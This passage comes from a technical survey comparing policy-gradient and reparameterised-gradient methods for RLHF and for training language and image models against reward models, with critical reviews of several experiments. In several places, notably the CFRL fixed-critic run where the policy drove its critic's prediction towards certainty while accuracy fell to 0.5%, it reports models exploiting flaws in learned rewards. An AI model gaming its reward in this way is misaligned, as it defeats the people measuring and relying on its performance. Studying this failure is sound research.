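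Gauthier and colleagues also checked their assumption of strong convexity, which requires the reward model's loss to curve upwards in every direction, so that it has a single best fit that changes smoothly with the data. The assumption was false at all 81 points they checked during training. Replacing $H$ by the identity nevertheless had little effect on the direction of the correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This check did not test the replacement of $\bar g$, which can reverse the sign. That replacement matters little in this experiment because the policy's responses all lay close together and had similar gradients, whereas responses from a language model vary much more.

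### The experiment with Llama

The language model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight short responses to one prompt, the program selected the one with the highest score, and the policy trained on it. FPO added its correction to the scores before selection. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human judges and preferred whichever response it assigned a higher probability per token.

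After training, Qwen3.5-9B compared the models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The win rates exclude ties.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8 |

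Relaxed FPO has a clear lead, but its correction had access to the judge's preferences when it selected responses. Lookahead is the version a developer could use, and its advantage is modest (one-sided p = 0.029). Each method had a single training run, so this p-value reflects variation between questions but not between runs. The lookahead estimate identified the direction of the reward model's error about 93% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed close to 49% for all three models.

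The relaxed result also has a simpler explanation. Because the judge was a copy of the starting model, correcting scores towards the judge's preferences favours responses to which the starting model assigns high probability, much as a KL penalty would. The reported comparisons do not include the starting model, so they cannot show whether relaxed FPO improved truthfulness or just prevented some of the damage from training. Caution may also have helped, since relaxed FPO declined to answer several of the published sample questions, including whether any common vaccines permanently change a person's DNA, and the instructions to Qwen penalised confident false statements.

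The theory also assumes that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates, but in this experiment both models updated once every four steps. Strong convexity is more plausible here than in the neural network experiment, because only the reward model's last layer was trainable, and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in that layer's weights.

### Other two-level formulations

Other researchers had already described RLHF as a two-level problem, and Gauthier and colleagues review several versions. STA-RLHF, by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, also makes the policy the leader, but uses nested gradient steps instead of deriving the steering term. Chu and colleagues set the policy against an adversarial distribution of preferences.

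PARL, by Chakraborty and colleagues, reverses the order. The reward model leads and the policy follows, so the gradient for the reward model accounts for how the policy will respond to it. Zeng and colleagues use the same order. For a policy that fully optimises a KL-penalised reward, the response has a simple formula:

$$\nabla_\phi\pi_r(y)=\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big).$$

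In the earlier example, where the optimal probabilities at $\beta=1$ were 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471, raising C's score by 0.1 would raise its probability by about 0.025. SAIL, by Ding and colleagues, uses this link between reward and optimal policy to avoid solving the inner problem separately.

The order determines which objective benefits from anticipating the other side's response. When the policy leads, training seeks a high score from the next reward model, which may not match true utility. When the reward model leads, a developer can choose $\phi$ to give the resulting policy high true utility. In the example with the harmful response, the developer would choose a large positive $\phi$, which makes the policy give the helpful response almost every time. The developer would have no reason to induce the harmful mixture, because its true utility is low. However, the developer has to measure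 true utility on each new policy's responses, which requires new human judgements.

### Models that reward themselves

Some methods drop the separate reward model and use the policy itself to score responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) analyses a version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Each round freezes a copy of the policy to supply the rewards, then trains a new policy on those rewards with a KL penalty.

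Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability over many responses, but that the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. The proof assumes, among other things, that the probability of the model's most likely response to each prompt always stays above a minimum and well ahead of the second most likely. The result concerns a different kind of success from the one at issue in alignment collapse, so it is not necessarily more optimistic. In the single-round proof, failure means that the model gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half, whether or not that response is good.

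In the running example, with a KL penalty of strength 1, each exact round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. They go from $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ to $(0.658,0.237,0.105)$ and then to $(0.866,0.112,0.022)$. The probability of the most likely response keeps rising, so training is succeeding by this measure. But the policy ends up always giving A, for an expected reward of 1, and never giving C, which has a reward of 2.

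## Experiments that compare the two gradients on language models

Researchers have compared the two gradients only on small language-model tasks, and the outcome depends on what the model generates. In a model that generates continuous vectors and converts them to tokens at the end, the reparameterised gradient was much less noisy and led to higher accuracy. For models that generate tokens one at a time, the main evidence is a single-author preprint with weak baselines.

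### Sequence training and text GANs

The choice between the two gradients arose with translation and summarisation models. These models learned from human-written examples, but researchers judged them by scores such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU has no derivative, so in 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE to train on such scores directly. They started from a supervised model because a random policy would almost never produce a good sentence.

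Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can be trained with either gradient. A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic outputs and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The discriminator acts as a reward model and is likewise differentiable. SeqGAN, published in 2016, nevertheless used REINFORCE, with the discriminator's output as the reward. In the same year, Matt Kusner and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato backpropagated from the discriminator through Gumbel-softmax. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) lists their work among the forerunners of the method described below. One difficulty with relaxed text is that the generator produces mixtures of tokens while real sentences consist of whole tokens, so a discriminator can tell them apart without learning anything about language.

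These experiments did not settle which gradient was better. In 2018, Massimo Caccia and colleagues found that, at the same level of diversity, ordinary supervised language models sampled at a suitable temperature produced better text than the GANs they tested. GANs are also poorly suited to comparing gradients, because the discriminator keeps changing and can itself cause a failure.

### GRADE

GRADE compares the two gradients on a larger language model, with a fixed reward model. Nel trained Qwen3-4B to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each prompt was the opening of an IMDB review, and the policy generated up to 64 tokens. The reward model was a second copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier on top, which Nel trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. The policy and the reward model therefore had the same vocabulary, which backpropagation through tokens requires.

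Plain GRADE passes Gumbel-softmax mixtures to the reward model. GRADE-STE, the recommended version, passes real tokens and uses the mixtures only to compute the derivative. The comparison methods were PPO and REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. Each method ran for 250 updates, with 16 responses per update.

| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Gradient standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
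| GRADE | 0.590 ± 0.393 | 0.587 | 68.44 |
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 ± 0.344 | 0.686 | 0.003 |
| PPO | 0.510 ± 0.313 | 0.573 | – |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 ± 0.378 | 0.654 | 0.050 |

The ± figures are probably standard deviations between test responses. If so, the averages over 25,000 test reviews are accurate to about 0.002, so the choice of test reviews does not explain the gaps. Differences between training runs might explain them, and Nel reports no repeated runs that could rule this out. The published significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they show only that those particular runs differed. On the validation reviews, GRADE-STE led REINFORCE by only 0.03.

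GRADE-STE also moved much further from the starting model, reaching a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. At the study's penalty strength of 0.1, a divergence of 11 subtracts 1.1 from the objective, which is more than GRADE-STE's entire reward. If the reported divergence is the one in the training loss, GRADE-STE finished with a penalised objective of about −0.35, compared with about 0.55 for REINFORCE, and so did worse on the objective that both methods were supposed to maximise. A fair comparison would measure each method's reward at the same divergence.

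Nel attributes GRADE-STE's success to its low gradient variance, "over 14×" lower than REINFORCE's. According to the text, the table's figures are standard deviations, which by themselves are a poor measure of gradient quality. Dividing every estimate by 10 would divide the standard deviation by 10 without making the direction more accurate. The useful quantity is the noise scale, which measures the scatter relative to the average gradient, but Nel does not report it.

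The paper also states, with a proof sketch, that Gumbel-softmax gradients never have higher variance than REINFORCE under mild conditions. The two-token example in an earlier section is a counterexample. Plain GRADE is another, since its standard deviation was more than 1,000 times that of REINFORCE and its gradient norms sometimes exceeded 200. High temperature probably contributed to this variance. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates but stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8. At a temperature of 2, the earlier draw of A, B and C would give weights of 0.33, 0.31 and 0.36, so the reward model would have scored nearly even blends of tokens.

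The PPO baseline was weak. With Nel's settings, the actual reward has a weight of only about 2% in the advantage estimate for the first of 64 tokens, and the rest comes from a critic trained on 4,000 responses. Nel did not test RLOO or GRPO. GRADE-STE also took about two hours to train on one GPU, while REINFORCE took one hour, so REINFORCE could have made twice as many updates in the same time.

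GRADE shows that a straight-through gradient can train a 4-billion-parameter model to raise a neural reward over 64 tokens without the training collapsing. The same reward model was used for training and for the test scores, so the results do not establish that the text improved. Sentiment is also an easy reward to raise, because a few positive words anywhere in the text can change the classifier's output.

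### A language model that generates continuous vectors

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, removed most of the obstacle by choosing a different kind of model. They used ELF-B, which has 105 million parameters. It starts with a random vector for every position in the response, refines all the vectors together over a series of steps, usually 64, and converts them to tokens only after the last one. Each step except the last computes an estimate of the finished vectors, moves towards it and adds fresh noise:

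$$z_k=\lambda_k z_{k-1}+\eta_k\,d_\theta(s_{k-1})+\psi_k\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $z_k$ holds the vectors after step $k$, $d_\theta$ is the network's estimate, and $s_{k-1}$ is the network's input, made up of the current vectors and its previous estimate. The numbers $\lambda_k$, $\eta_k$ and $\psi_k$ are fixed. The parameters and the noise are separate, so reparameterisation works at every such step.

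The final conversion to tokens still blocks the gradient, and so does the reward, which comes from a program that checks the answer and returns 0 or 1. Han and colleagues therefore trained a critic to predict the probability of a correct final answer from the half-finished vectors. Their method, CFRL, differentiates this prediction through one step chosen at random from the middle of the process, because the vectors contain little information about the outcome in the earliest steps and the outcome is mostly settled by the last ones.

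At a given step, the score-function estimate multiplies the noise $\varepsilon_k$ by the response's advantage, while the reparameterised estimate uses the critic's slope instead of that product. Both are then multiplied by the derivative of the same network. If the critic were exact, integration by parts would make the two estimates agree on average for the path through $z_k$. Their variances differ greatly. An answer in one of the tasks has 56 positions with 512 numbers each, so a full run of 64 steps adds about 1.8 million random numbers. The score-function method multiplies all of them by a single advantage, including those that had no effect on the answer.

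Han and colleagues used four kinds of puzzle. In Game24, the solver uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, such as 2, 3, 4 and 5 (here $2\times(3+4+5)$). Countdown is similar but has other targets and up to five numbers. The other two are Sudoku and Knights-and-Knaves, in which the solver works out which characters always lie. They began with supervised training on each puzzle. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes GPT-2, an ordinary token-by-token model of similar size, for comparison.

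| Model and training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights-and-Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, supervised | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| + score-function gradient | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| + reparameterised, simple critic | 47.4 | 64.1 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| + reparameterised, per-position critic | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-2, supervised | 45.1 | 0.8 | 92.7 | 28.0 |
| + token-level policy gradient | 60.9 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 46.7 |

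The simple critic averages its internal features over all positions and then makes one prediction. The per-position critic makes a prediction at every position and then combines these predictions.

The reparameterised gradient with the per-position critic gave the best ELF-B result on every puzzle, though its lead on Sudoku was under one point. The Game24 scores come from about 800 test prompts, many of them the same four numbers in a different order, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but the 14.2-point gain is too large to be.

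But policy gradients raised GPT-2's accuracy by 18.7 points on Game24 and 15.8 on Countdown, larger gains than any method achieved with ELF-B on those puzzles. The weak score-function results in the table therefore come from combining that gradient with ELF-B and do not extend to models that generate tokens.

The Knights-and-Knaves result is less impressive than it looks. Han and colleagues started from an early checkpoint to leave room for improvement, and four more passes through the supervised data would have given 99.7%. Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers reached 99.6% from the same checkpoint, with no gradient through any reward, though it reached only 46.4% on Countdown.

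### Measuring both gradients before training

Accuracy after training depends on many choices besides the gradient, so Han and colleagues also measured the gradients directly. They drew Game24 responses from the supervised model, split them at random into two halves, and computed the cosine similarity between the halves' average gradients. If the gradient contains a consistent signal, this similarity approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. As a control, they set every advantage to 1, which makes the true average gradient zero.

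| Gradient | 256 responses | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, score-function, average reward subtracted | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| ELF-B, score-function, GRPO advantages | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| ELF-B, zero-mean control | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| ELF-B, reparameterised | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, token-level GRPO | near 0 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

At 2,048 responses, the score-function gradient of ELF-B still looked the same as the control. The reparameterised gradient was already consistent at 256.

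These cosines also give a rough estimate of the noise scale, $\nu$, because the expected cosine with $B$ responses in each half is about $1/(1+\nu/B)$. All three reparameterised values imply a noise scale of 32 to 34. The noise scale is between 1,000 and 2,000 for GPT-2 and probably above 10,000 for ELF-B's score-function gradient. GPT-2's large gains in training confirm that its gradient is usable despite the noise.

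A badly wrong critic could also produce gradients that agree between halves, so Han and colleagues tested whether each gradient points in a useful direction. They took a single step along each average gradient, using 1,024 responses, and measured the change in accuracy on held-out puzzles. They expressed the step length as a fraction of the total distance a full CFRL run moves the weights.

| Step length | Reparameterised | Score-function | Random direction |
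|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 1/4 | +4.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| 1/2 | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The reparameterised steps of length 1/4 and 1/2 gained over four points on Game24, with confidence intervals well above zero. On Countdown the largest gain was 3.9 points. The score-function direction was much weaker but may have helped a little. At a step length of 1/16, its gain on Game24 had a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7 points, but with so many step lengths tested, one or two intervals could exclude zero by chance.

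These steps used the scaling of AdamW, a standard optimiser that evens out the size of the updates to different weights. Without this scaling, a reparameterised step of length 1/4 lowered accuracy by 13 points, and one of length 1/2 reduced it to zero. More than 90% of the squared length of each gradient lay in 1% of the weights, so an unscaled step moved those weights far beyond the region where the critic was accurate.

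### Separating the estimator from the critic

The two ELF-B gradients used different amounts of data. Before the measurements above, the critic had trained on about 16,000 Game24 responses that the program had already marked, while the score-function gradient used only the rewards of the responses in the test. Some of the apparent saving (256 responses instead of more than 2,048) therefore comes from earlier responses that the comparison does not count.

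The missing control is a score-function gradient that uses the critic's predictions instead of the final reward. A simple calculation suggests that it would still be noisy. Suppose that the critic's prediction is linear near the current vectors, with slope $v$, and that a step adds $n$ independent standard normal numbers. With the best baseline, the score-function estimate is $(v\cdot\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. Its average is the correct gradient, $v$, but its variance is $(n+1)\|v\|^2$, so its noise scale is $n+1$, or about 28,700 for one Game24 step. The reparameterised estimate is $v$ for every draw of the noise. These figures are for the gradient with respect to the vectors and would change once it is passed back to the weights, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the estimator matters as well as the critic.

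The score-function version also leaves out part of the gradient, because it treats the network's stored estimates as constants. Each estimate is an input to the network's next step and depends on $\theta$ without any added noise. CFRL's reparameterised gradient includes this path. When Han and colleagues removed the estimate from the critic's input, the correlation between the critic's prediction and the outcome fell from 0.93 to 0.53. The score-function gradient may therefore have looked like noise partly because it omitted the path with most of the signal.

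The score-function runs in the main comparison took one update per batch. With two updates and PPO-style clipping, their Game24 score rose to between 50.0 and 51.1 in different runs, about the same as CFRL with the simple critic. Roughly half of CFRL's gain on Game24 thus came from changing the critic's design while keeping the same estimator. CFRL maximises the critic's log-odds of success. Maximising the probability instead, which corresponds to maximising expected reward, lowered the best Game24 score by 4.0 points.

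Score-function runs used less compute, with about 1.2 million passes each through the network that refines the vectors, compared with 4 to 6 million for most CFRL runs. But switching the score-function runs to the 64-step generation procedure, which takes more compute, improved their results by only 3.5 points on Game24 and 0.1 on Countdown, so the extra passes are not the main reason for CFRL's lead.

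### What happened with a fixed critic

During training, CFRL alternates between updating the policy and refitting the critic's last layers on newly graded responses. When Han and colleagues left out the refitting, Game24 accuracy rose to 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%.

The policy exploited the critic during training. After 250 updates, the critic's average output was about 3 on the log-odds scale, a predicted 95% chance of success, and 78% of the answers were correct. By 1,500 updates, the output had passed 80, a predicted chance of almost 100%, and none of the answers was correct. Training the initial critic on more responses did not prevent this.

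| Critic in the Game24 runs | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, last layers refitted | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| All layers refitted | 49.7 | 49.3 |
| Never refitted | 49.3 | 0.5 |
| No access to the previous estimate | 47.0 | 12.9 |
| Random initial weights | 37.9 | 4.1 |

The failure matters for RLHF because a reward model usually stays fixed during training too. The critic in CFRL was easy to correct because a program marked every new answer, but retraining a reward model takes new human judgements.

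Han and colleagues did not include a score-function run against the same frozen critic, so the experiment does not show that reparameterisation exploits a learned reward faster than reinforcement learning does.

### SofT-GRPO

The name "reparameterisation" also appears in methods that never differentiate the reward. SofT-GRPO, for example, trains models to reason in mixtures of tokens, an approach called soft thinking. At each reasoning step, the model uses Gumbel-softmax to blend token embeddings and passes the blend to the next step. It writes the final answer in ordinary tokens.

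Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, treat the noisy log-probabilities $g_i=\log p_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the Gumbel noise, as the action. These have a known density, whose logarithm is

$$\sum_i\Big[-(g_i-\log p_i)-e^{-(g_i-\log p_i)}\Big].$$

Training multiplies the gradient of this expression by the GRPO advantage, with PPO's clipping. This is a score-function gradient for a continuous action.

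The choice of action affects how noisy the gradient is. Differentiating the expression with respect to $\log p_i$ gives $1-e^{-\varepsilon_i}$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 for every token, however unlikely. For a token with probability 0.001, the gradient with respect to its logit therefore has a variance of about 1, compared with $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001, under ordinary sampling. This would be a serious problem over a whole vocabulary, but Zheng and colleagues keep only the five most likely tokens at each step.

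One experiment trained three models on mathematics problems and compared them with the same models trained by ordinary GRPO. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@32 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | GRPO, Pass@1 | SofT-GRPO, Pass@1 | GRPO, Pass@32 | SofT-GRPO, Pass@32 |
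|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.28 | 61.39 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32.60 | 32.83 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.69 | 73.74 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

The Pass@1 differences are negligible. The Pass@32 gains are more consistent, but two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either raises the average by 0.67 points. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, three such problems account for 2.0 points of the 2.8-point gain. Part of the advantage also comes from GRPO lowering Pass@32 below the untrained model's score in two of the three cases.

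The method was sensitive to its settings. Training used a Gumbel-softmax temperature of 0.1, at which most mixtures are close to a single token. Raising it to 0.25 made training collapse, as did removing a filter that excludes improbable tokens. Zheng and colleagues think the policy had drifted towards mixtures unlike any token embedding in its original training.

### Temperature failures in a chess model

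*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) used Gumbel noise in a chess-playing model. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, takes four silent reasoning steps before it writes an explanation and a move. In the main version, each silent step feeds the network's internal state back in as the next input. The model is then trained using GRPO with a reward for legal, strong moves, but GRPO's gradient reaches only the written words.

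In a second version, the model drew a real token at each silent step with Gumbel noise, and training used the straight-through derivative. This gives a hybrid of the two gradients. The reward multiplies the log-probability of the written words, as in reinforcement learning, and the derivative of that log-probability passes back through the silent tokens.

Kshirsagar found a workable temperature on the third attempt. At a temperature of 1, sampling almost always picked the most likely token, so there was hardly any variation to learn from. At 8, the output was incoherent. A temperature of 4 worked, with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens.

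The range was so narrow because the vocabulary is large. In this set-up the temperature divides the logits before the noise is added, so it changes which token is chosen as well as how smooth the derivative is. Suppose the most likely token leads each of 150,000 others by 15 logits. At a temperature of 1, it is chosen in 96% of draws. At 8, its lead shrinks to less than 2 logits, and there are so many other tokens that it is chosen in only about 4 draws in 100,000. With the same initial lead over only 19 other tokens, it is chosen in 69% of draws at a temperature of 4.

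After 150 updates, the Gumbel version made legal moves in 50 of 100 test positions, up from 44, while the main version went from 48 to 61. The Gumbel version still wrongly claimed checkmate in 15 positions, and the main version did so in none. Each result comes from one training run, and with 100 positions the standard error of each score is about 5 points.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the content of the silent steps did not seem to affect the moves. Replacing the main version's silent states with random vectors of similar size left its legal-move rate essentially unchanged, at 60% against 58%. A better gradient into those steps may therefore have had little to improve. Kshirsagar makes a similar point and adds that the bias of the straight-through estimator could equally be the explanation.

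### Discrete diffusion models

A discrete diffusion model generates a whole sequence at once, like ELF-B, but works with tokens throughout. In the most common type, every position starts as a blank and the model fills in more of them at each step. Both gradients are harder to use here. A reparameterised gradient has to pass through many rounds of token choices, while a policy gradient needs the probability of the finished text, which takes a lot of computation because the model could have filled in the blanks in many different orders.

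Researchers have compared the two gradients most directly on DNA design. DRAKES, which Chenyu Wang and colleagues published in 2024, backpropagates a learned reward through the sampling steps with Gumbel-softmax. SEPO (score entropy policy optimisation), which Oussama Zekri and Nicolas Boullé proposed in 2025, uses a policy gradient. Zekri and Boullé reported higher predicted activity for SEPO than for DRAKES on a task of designing DNA sequences that increase gene activity.

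DNA should favour Gumbel-softmax because it has only four letters, and a blend of four embeddings is much less strange than a blend of thousands. This makes the policy gradient's lead notable. However, the activity scores come from neural networks rather than laboratory measurements, and the two methods differ in more than their gradients.

Policy gradients have had modest results on text diffusion models. Han and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on their four puzzles using diffu-GRPO, which approximates each token's probability from a single pass with the whole response blanked out. Accuracy rose by less than three points on every puzzle. They did not train LLaDA with a reparameterised gradient, so this experiment does not show whether Gumbel-softmax would have done better.

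### Gradient quality and final performance

A cleaner gradient at the start of training does not guarantee a better policy at the end. On the same responses from the same policy, the two CFRL critics predicted outcomes equally well, and their gradients were similarly consistent and pointed in similar directions (cosines between 0.83 and 0.90). Yet the policies trained with them scored 51.2% and 58.2% on Game24. When Han and colleagues swapped the critics after 250 updates, each run's score moved to the level typical of its new critic. The difference came from how the critic and the policy changed together, which measurements at a fixed policy cannot capture.

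The experiment most relevant to choosing an RLHF method is still missing. It would train an ordinary token-by-token model against a reward model fitted to human preferences, once with a straight-through gradient and once with well-tuned RLOO or GRPO, using equal compute and several runs of each. People or an independent model would judge the results at matched KL divergences. GRADE comes closest, but it uses a sentiment classifier for its reward, reports one run per method, has no independent judge and limits responses to 64 tokens. None of these studies backpropagates a reward through the hundreds or thousands of sampled tokens in a typical chatbot response, where a relaxation's bias can build up most and memory use is highest.

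## Experiments on image generators, and exploitation of flawed rewards

Since 2023, researchers have trained image generators both by backpropagating the reward and by using policy gradients. Backpropagation raises the reward with far fewer reward evaluations. It probably also starts exploiting the reward model's flaws sooner, but it is unclear whether backpropagation does more damage for the same gain in reward.

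### Two gradients for one denoising step

Let $x_T$ be the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and $x_0$ the image it produces after $T$ denoising steps. Given a prompt $c$, one step is

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)+\sigma_t\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and $\varepsilon_t$ is standard normal noise. As in ELF-B, the parameters and the noise are separate, so reparameterisation needs no relaxation. The reward model reads pixels, which are continuous, and the finished image is the kind of input it was trained on.

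*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats the same denoising process as an MDP. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, less noisy image, and the reward arrives after the last step. Each action is drawn from a normal distribution, so its log-probability is easy to compute exactly, but the probability of the finished image is hard to compute exactly because many denoising paths could lead to it.

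Both gradients multiply the derivative of $\mu_\theta$ by a vector that indicates how the step should change:

$$\text{score-function: }\; r(x_0)\,\frac{\varepsilon_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad\text{reparameterised: }\;\nabla_{x_{t-1}}r(x_0).$$

The integration by parts shown earlier implies that the two vectors have the same average for a smooth reward, but their noise differs greatly. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, denoises a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, then decodes it into 512 × 512 pixels. Fifty random steps therefore add about 820,000 random numbers, and the score-function estimate uses a single reward for all of them, as with ELF-B. That estimate also divides by $\sigma_t$, so it becomes noisier in steps that add little noise.

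### Policy gradients: DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation). One version of DDPO uses plain REINFORCE, and another reuses images with probability ratios and clipping. The three tasks were to produce images with small files, images with large files, and images that score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. DDPO beat reward-weighted supervised training on all three. The supervised method has to use an approximate likelihood for the whole image, whereas DDPO uses the exact likelihood of each denoising step.

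DPOK, also from 2023, added a KL penalty to a similar policy gradient. According to Black and colleagues, DPOK used a single reward based on human preferences and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

Flow-GRPO extended the approach in 2025 to flow models, which normally turn starting noise into an image without adding more noise. A policy gradient needs randomly sampled steps, so Flow-GRPO uses a random process designed to keep the same distribution of images at every noise level. A successor, TempFlow-GRPO, improves credit assignment by branching. It returns to an intermediate image, adds different noise at that one step to create several versions, and finishes each deterministically. Any difference between their rewards therefore comes from the noise at that step.

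### Direct backpropagation: DRaFT and AlignProp

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), which generates an image, scores it and backpropagates from the score through the decoder and the denoising steps. AlignProp, from the same year, does much the same. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) contrasts both with earlier work because they score the finished image. ReFL, an earlier method, stops at a random late step, predicts the clean image from there and scores the prediction.

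Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO on the aesthetic reward, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations. DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster. DRaFT also needs a backward pass for each evaluation, but the extra compute is far too small to account for the gap. The comparison used corrected DDPO results, which DDPO's developers supplied because their published runs had a bug. The comparison predates branching and the other refinements of policy gradients.

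Models trained on one human-preference reward, PickScore, also improved on another, HPSv2, which they were not trained on. After a larger run that combined three rewards, the model produced faithful images for "a raccoon washing dishes" almost every time, compared with less than half the time before training.

### Memory and truncated backpropagation

DRaFT reduces the memory needed to backpropagate through 50 steps by using gradient checkpointing, which stores only each step's input and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. For Stable Diffusion, this means storing about 820,000 numbers per image. DRaFT also uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

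Even with enough memory, backpropagating through the whole chain worked badly. The gradient is multiplied by the derivative of every later step. If each step enlarged it by 10%, 50 steps would enlarge it by a factor of 117. Clark and colleagues found that gradient size grew with the number of steps, and that limiting it helped only partly. On the aesthetic reward, results got worse when they backpropagated through more than the last 10 steps.

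Backpropagating through only the last step gave the highest reward for a given amount of computation. This truncated gradient is biased because it leaves out how the earlier steps affect the reward. It works partly because the network uses the same weights at every step, so an update computed from the last step changes the others too. Clark and colleagues applied the trained weights during only part of the process and found from the resulting images that the early steps mattered as well as the late ones.

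A variant called DRaFT-LV reduces the remaining noise in the gradient estimate. It adds fresh noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy in one step and adds up the reward gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as ordinary last-step DRaFT, using about 10% more computation.

Policy gradients can also run into memory limits. An implementation of DDPO in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could compute log-probabilities for at most two denoising steps. This limit is not inherent in the method, because the score-function gradient is a sum of separate terms. A program can backpropagate through one step, add the result to a running total and discard the intermediate values before starting the next step.

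### Rewards without a slope

For one of their DDPO rewards, Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that reads images, to describe each picture, and then measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The description consists of sampled words, so backpropagation from the reward would meet the same obstacle as in a language model. DDPO made images follow their prompts more closely. This included "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never managed, so the improvement on that prompt must have carried over from training on others.

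Direct backpropagation needs a substitute for rewards that are not differentiable, and the substitute may measure something different. DDPO minimised the size of the compressed file. Clark and colleagues built a differentiable version of JPEG compression and minimised the difference between each image and its compressed copy. Both rewards favour simple images, but they could rank two images differently.

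Another option is to fit a neural network to the reward and differentiate that. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that this requires collecting data and training a model even when accurate rewards are available. The network also introduces new errors that the policy can exploit. The approach can still work well. According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), the LaSRO method learned a differentiable substitute for the reward that takes the compressed image as input, and outperformed DDPO on a generator with only two steps.

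### Reward Score Matching

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that both families can be written as versions of one regression problem. At each noise level, a diffusion model learns the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The literature calls this direction the score, which has nothing to do with the reward model's score. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best fine-tuned direction is

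$$s^\star(x_t)=s_{\text{ref}}(x_t)+\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_{x_t}V_t(x_t),$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ belongs to the starting model and $V_t$ is the value of the noisy image, taking future rewards and penalties into account. Every method has to estimate the slope of $V_t$. First-order methods use the slope of the reward, and zeroth-order methods use rewards multiplied by noise.

| Method | Estimate | Image that receives the reward |
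|---|---|---|
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | Zeroth-order | Finished image |
| TempFlow-GRPO | Zeroth-order | Several finished images per branching point |
| DRaFT | First-order | Finished image |
| ReFL, VGG-Flow | First-order | Prediction from the current step |
| Residual ∇-DB, SQDF | First-order | Prediction from one step later |

The last four methods in the table save computation by scoring a predicted image, but early in denoising this prediction is an average of many possible images. Suppose an image is a single number $x$, which will end at $+1$ with probability $p$ and at $-1$ otherwise, and the reward is $(1+x)^2/4$. The expected reward is $p$, but the predicted image is $2p-1$, and its reward is $p^2$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is 1 for the expected reward and $2p$ for the estimate, so at $p=0.1$ the estimated slope is a fifth of the true slope. Mixtures of tokens cause a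 similar problem for text reward models.

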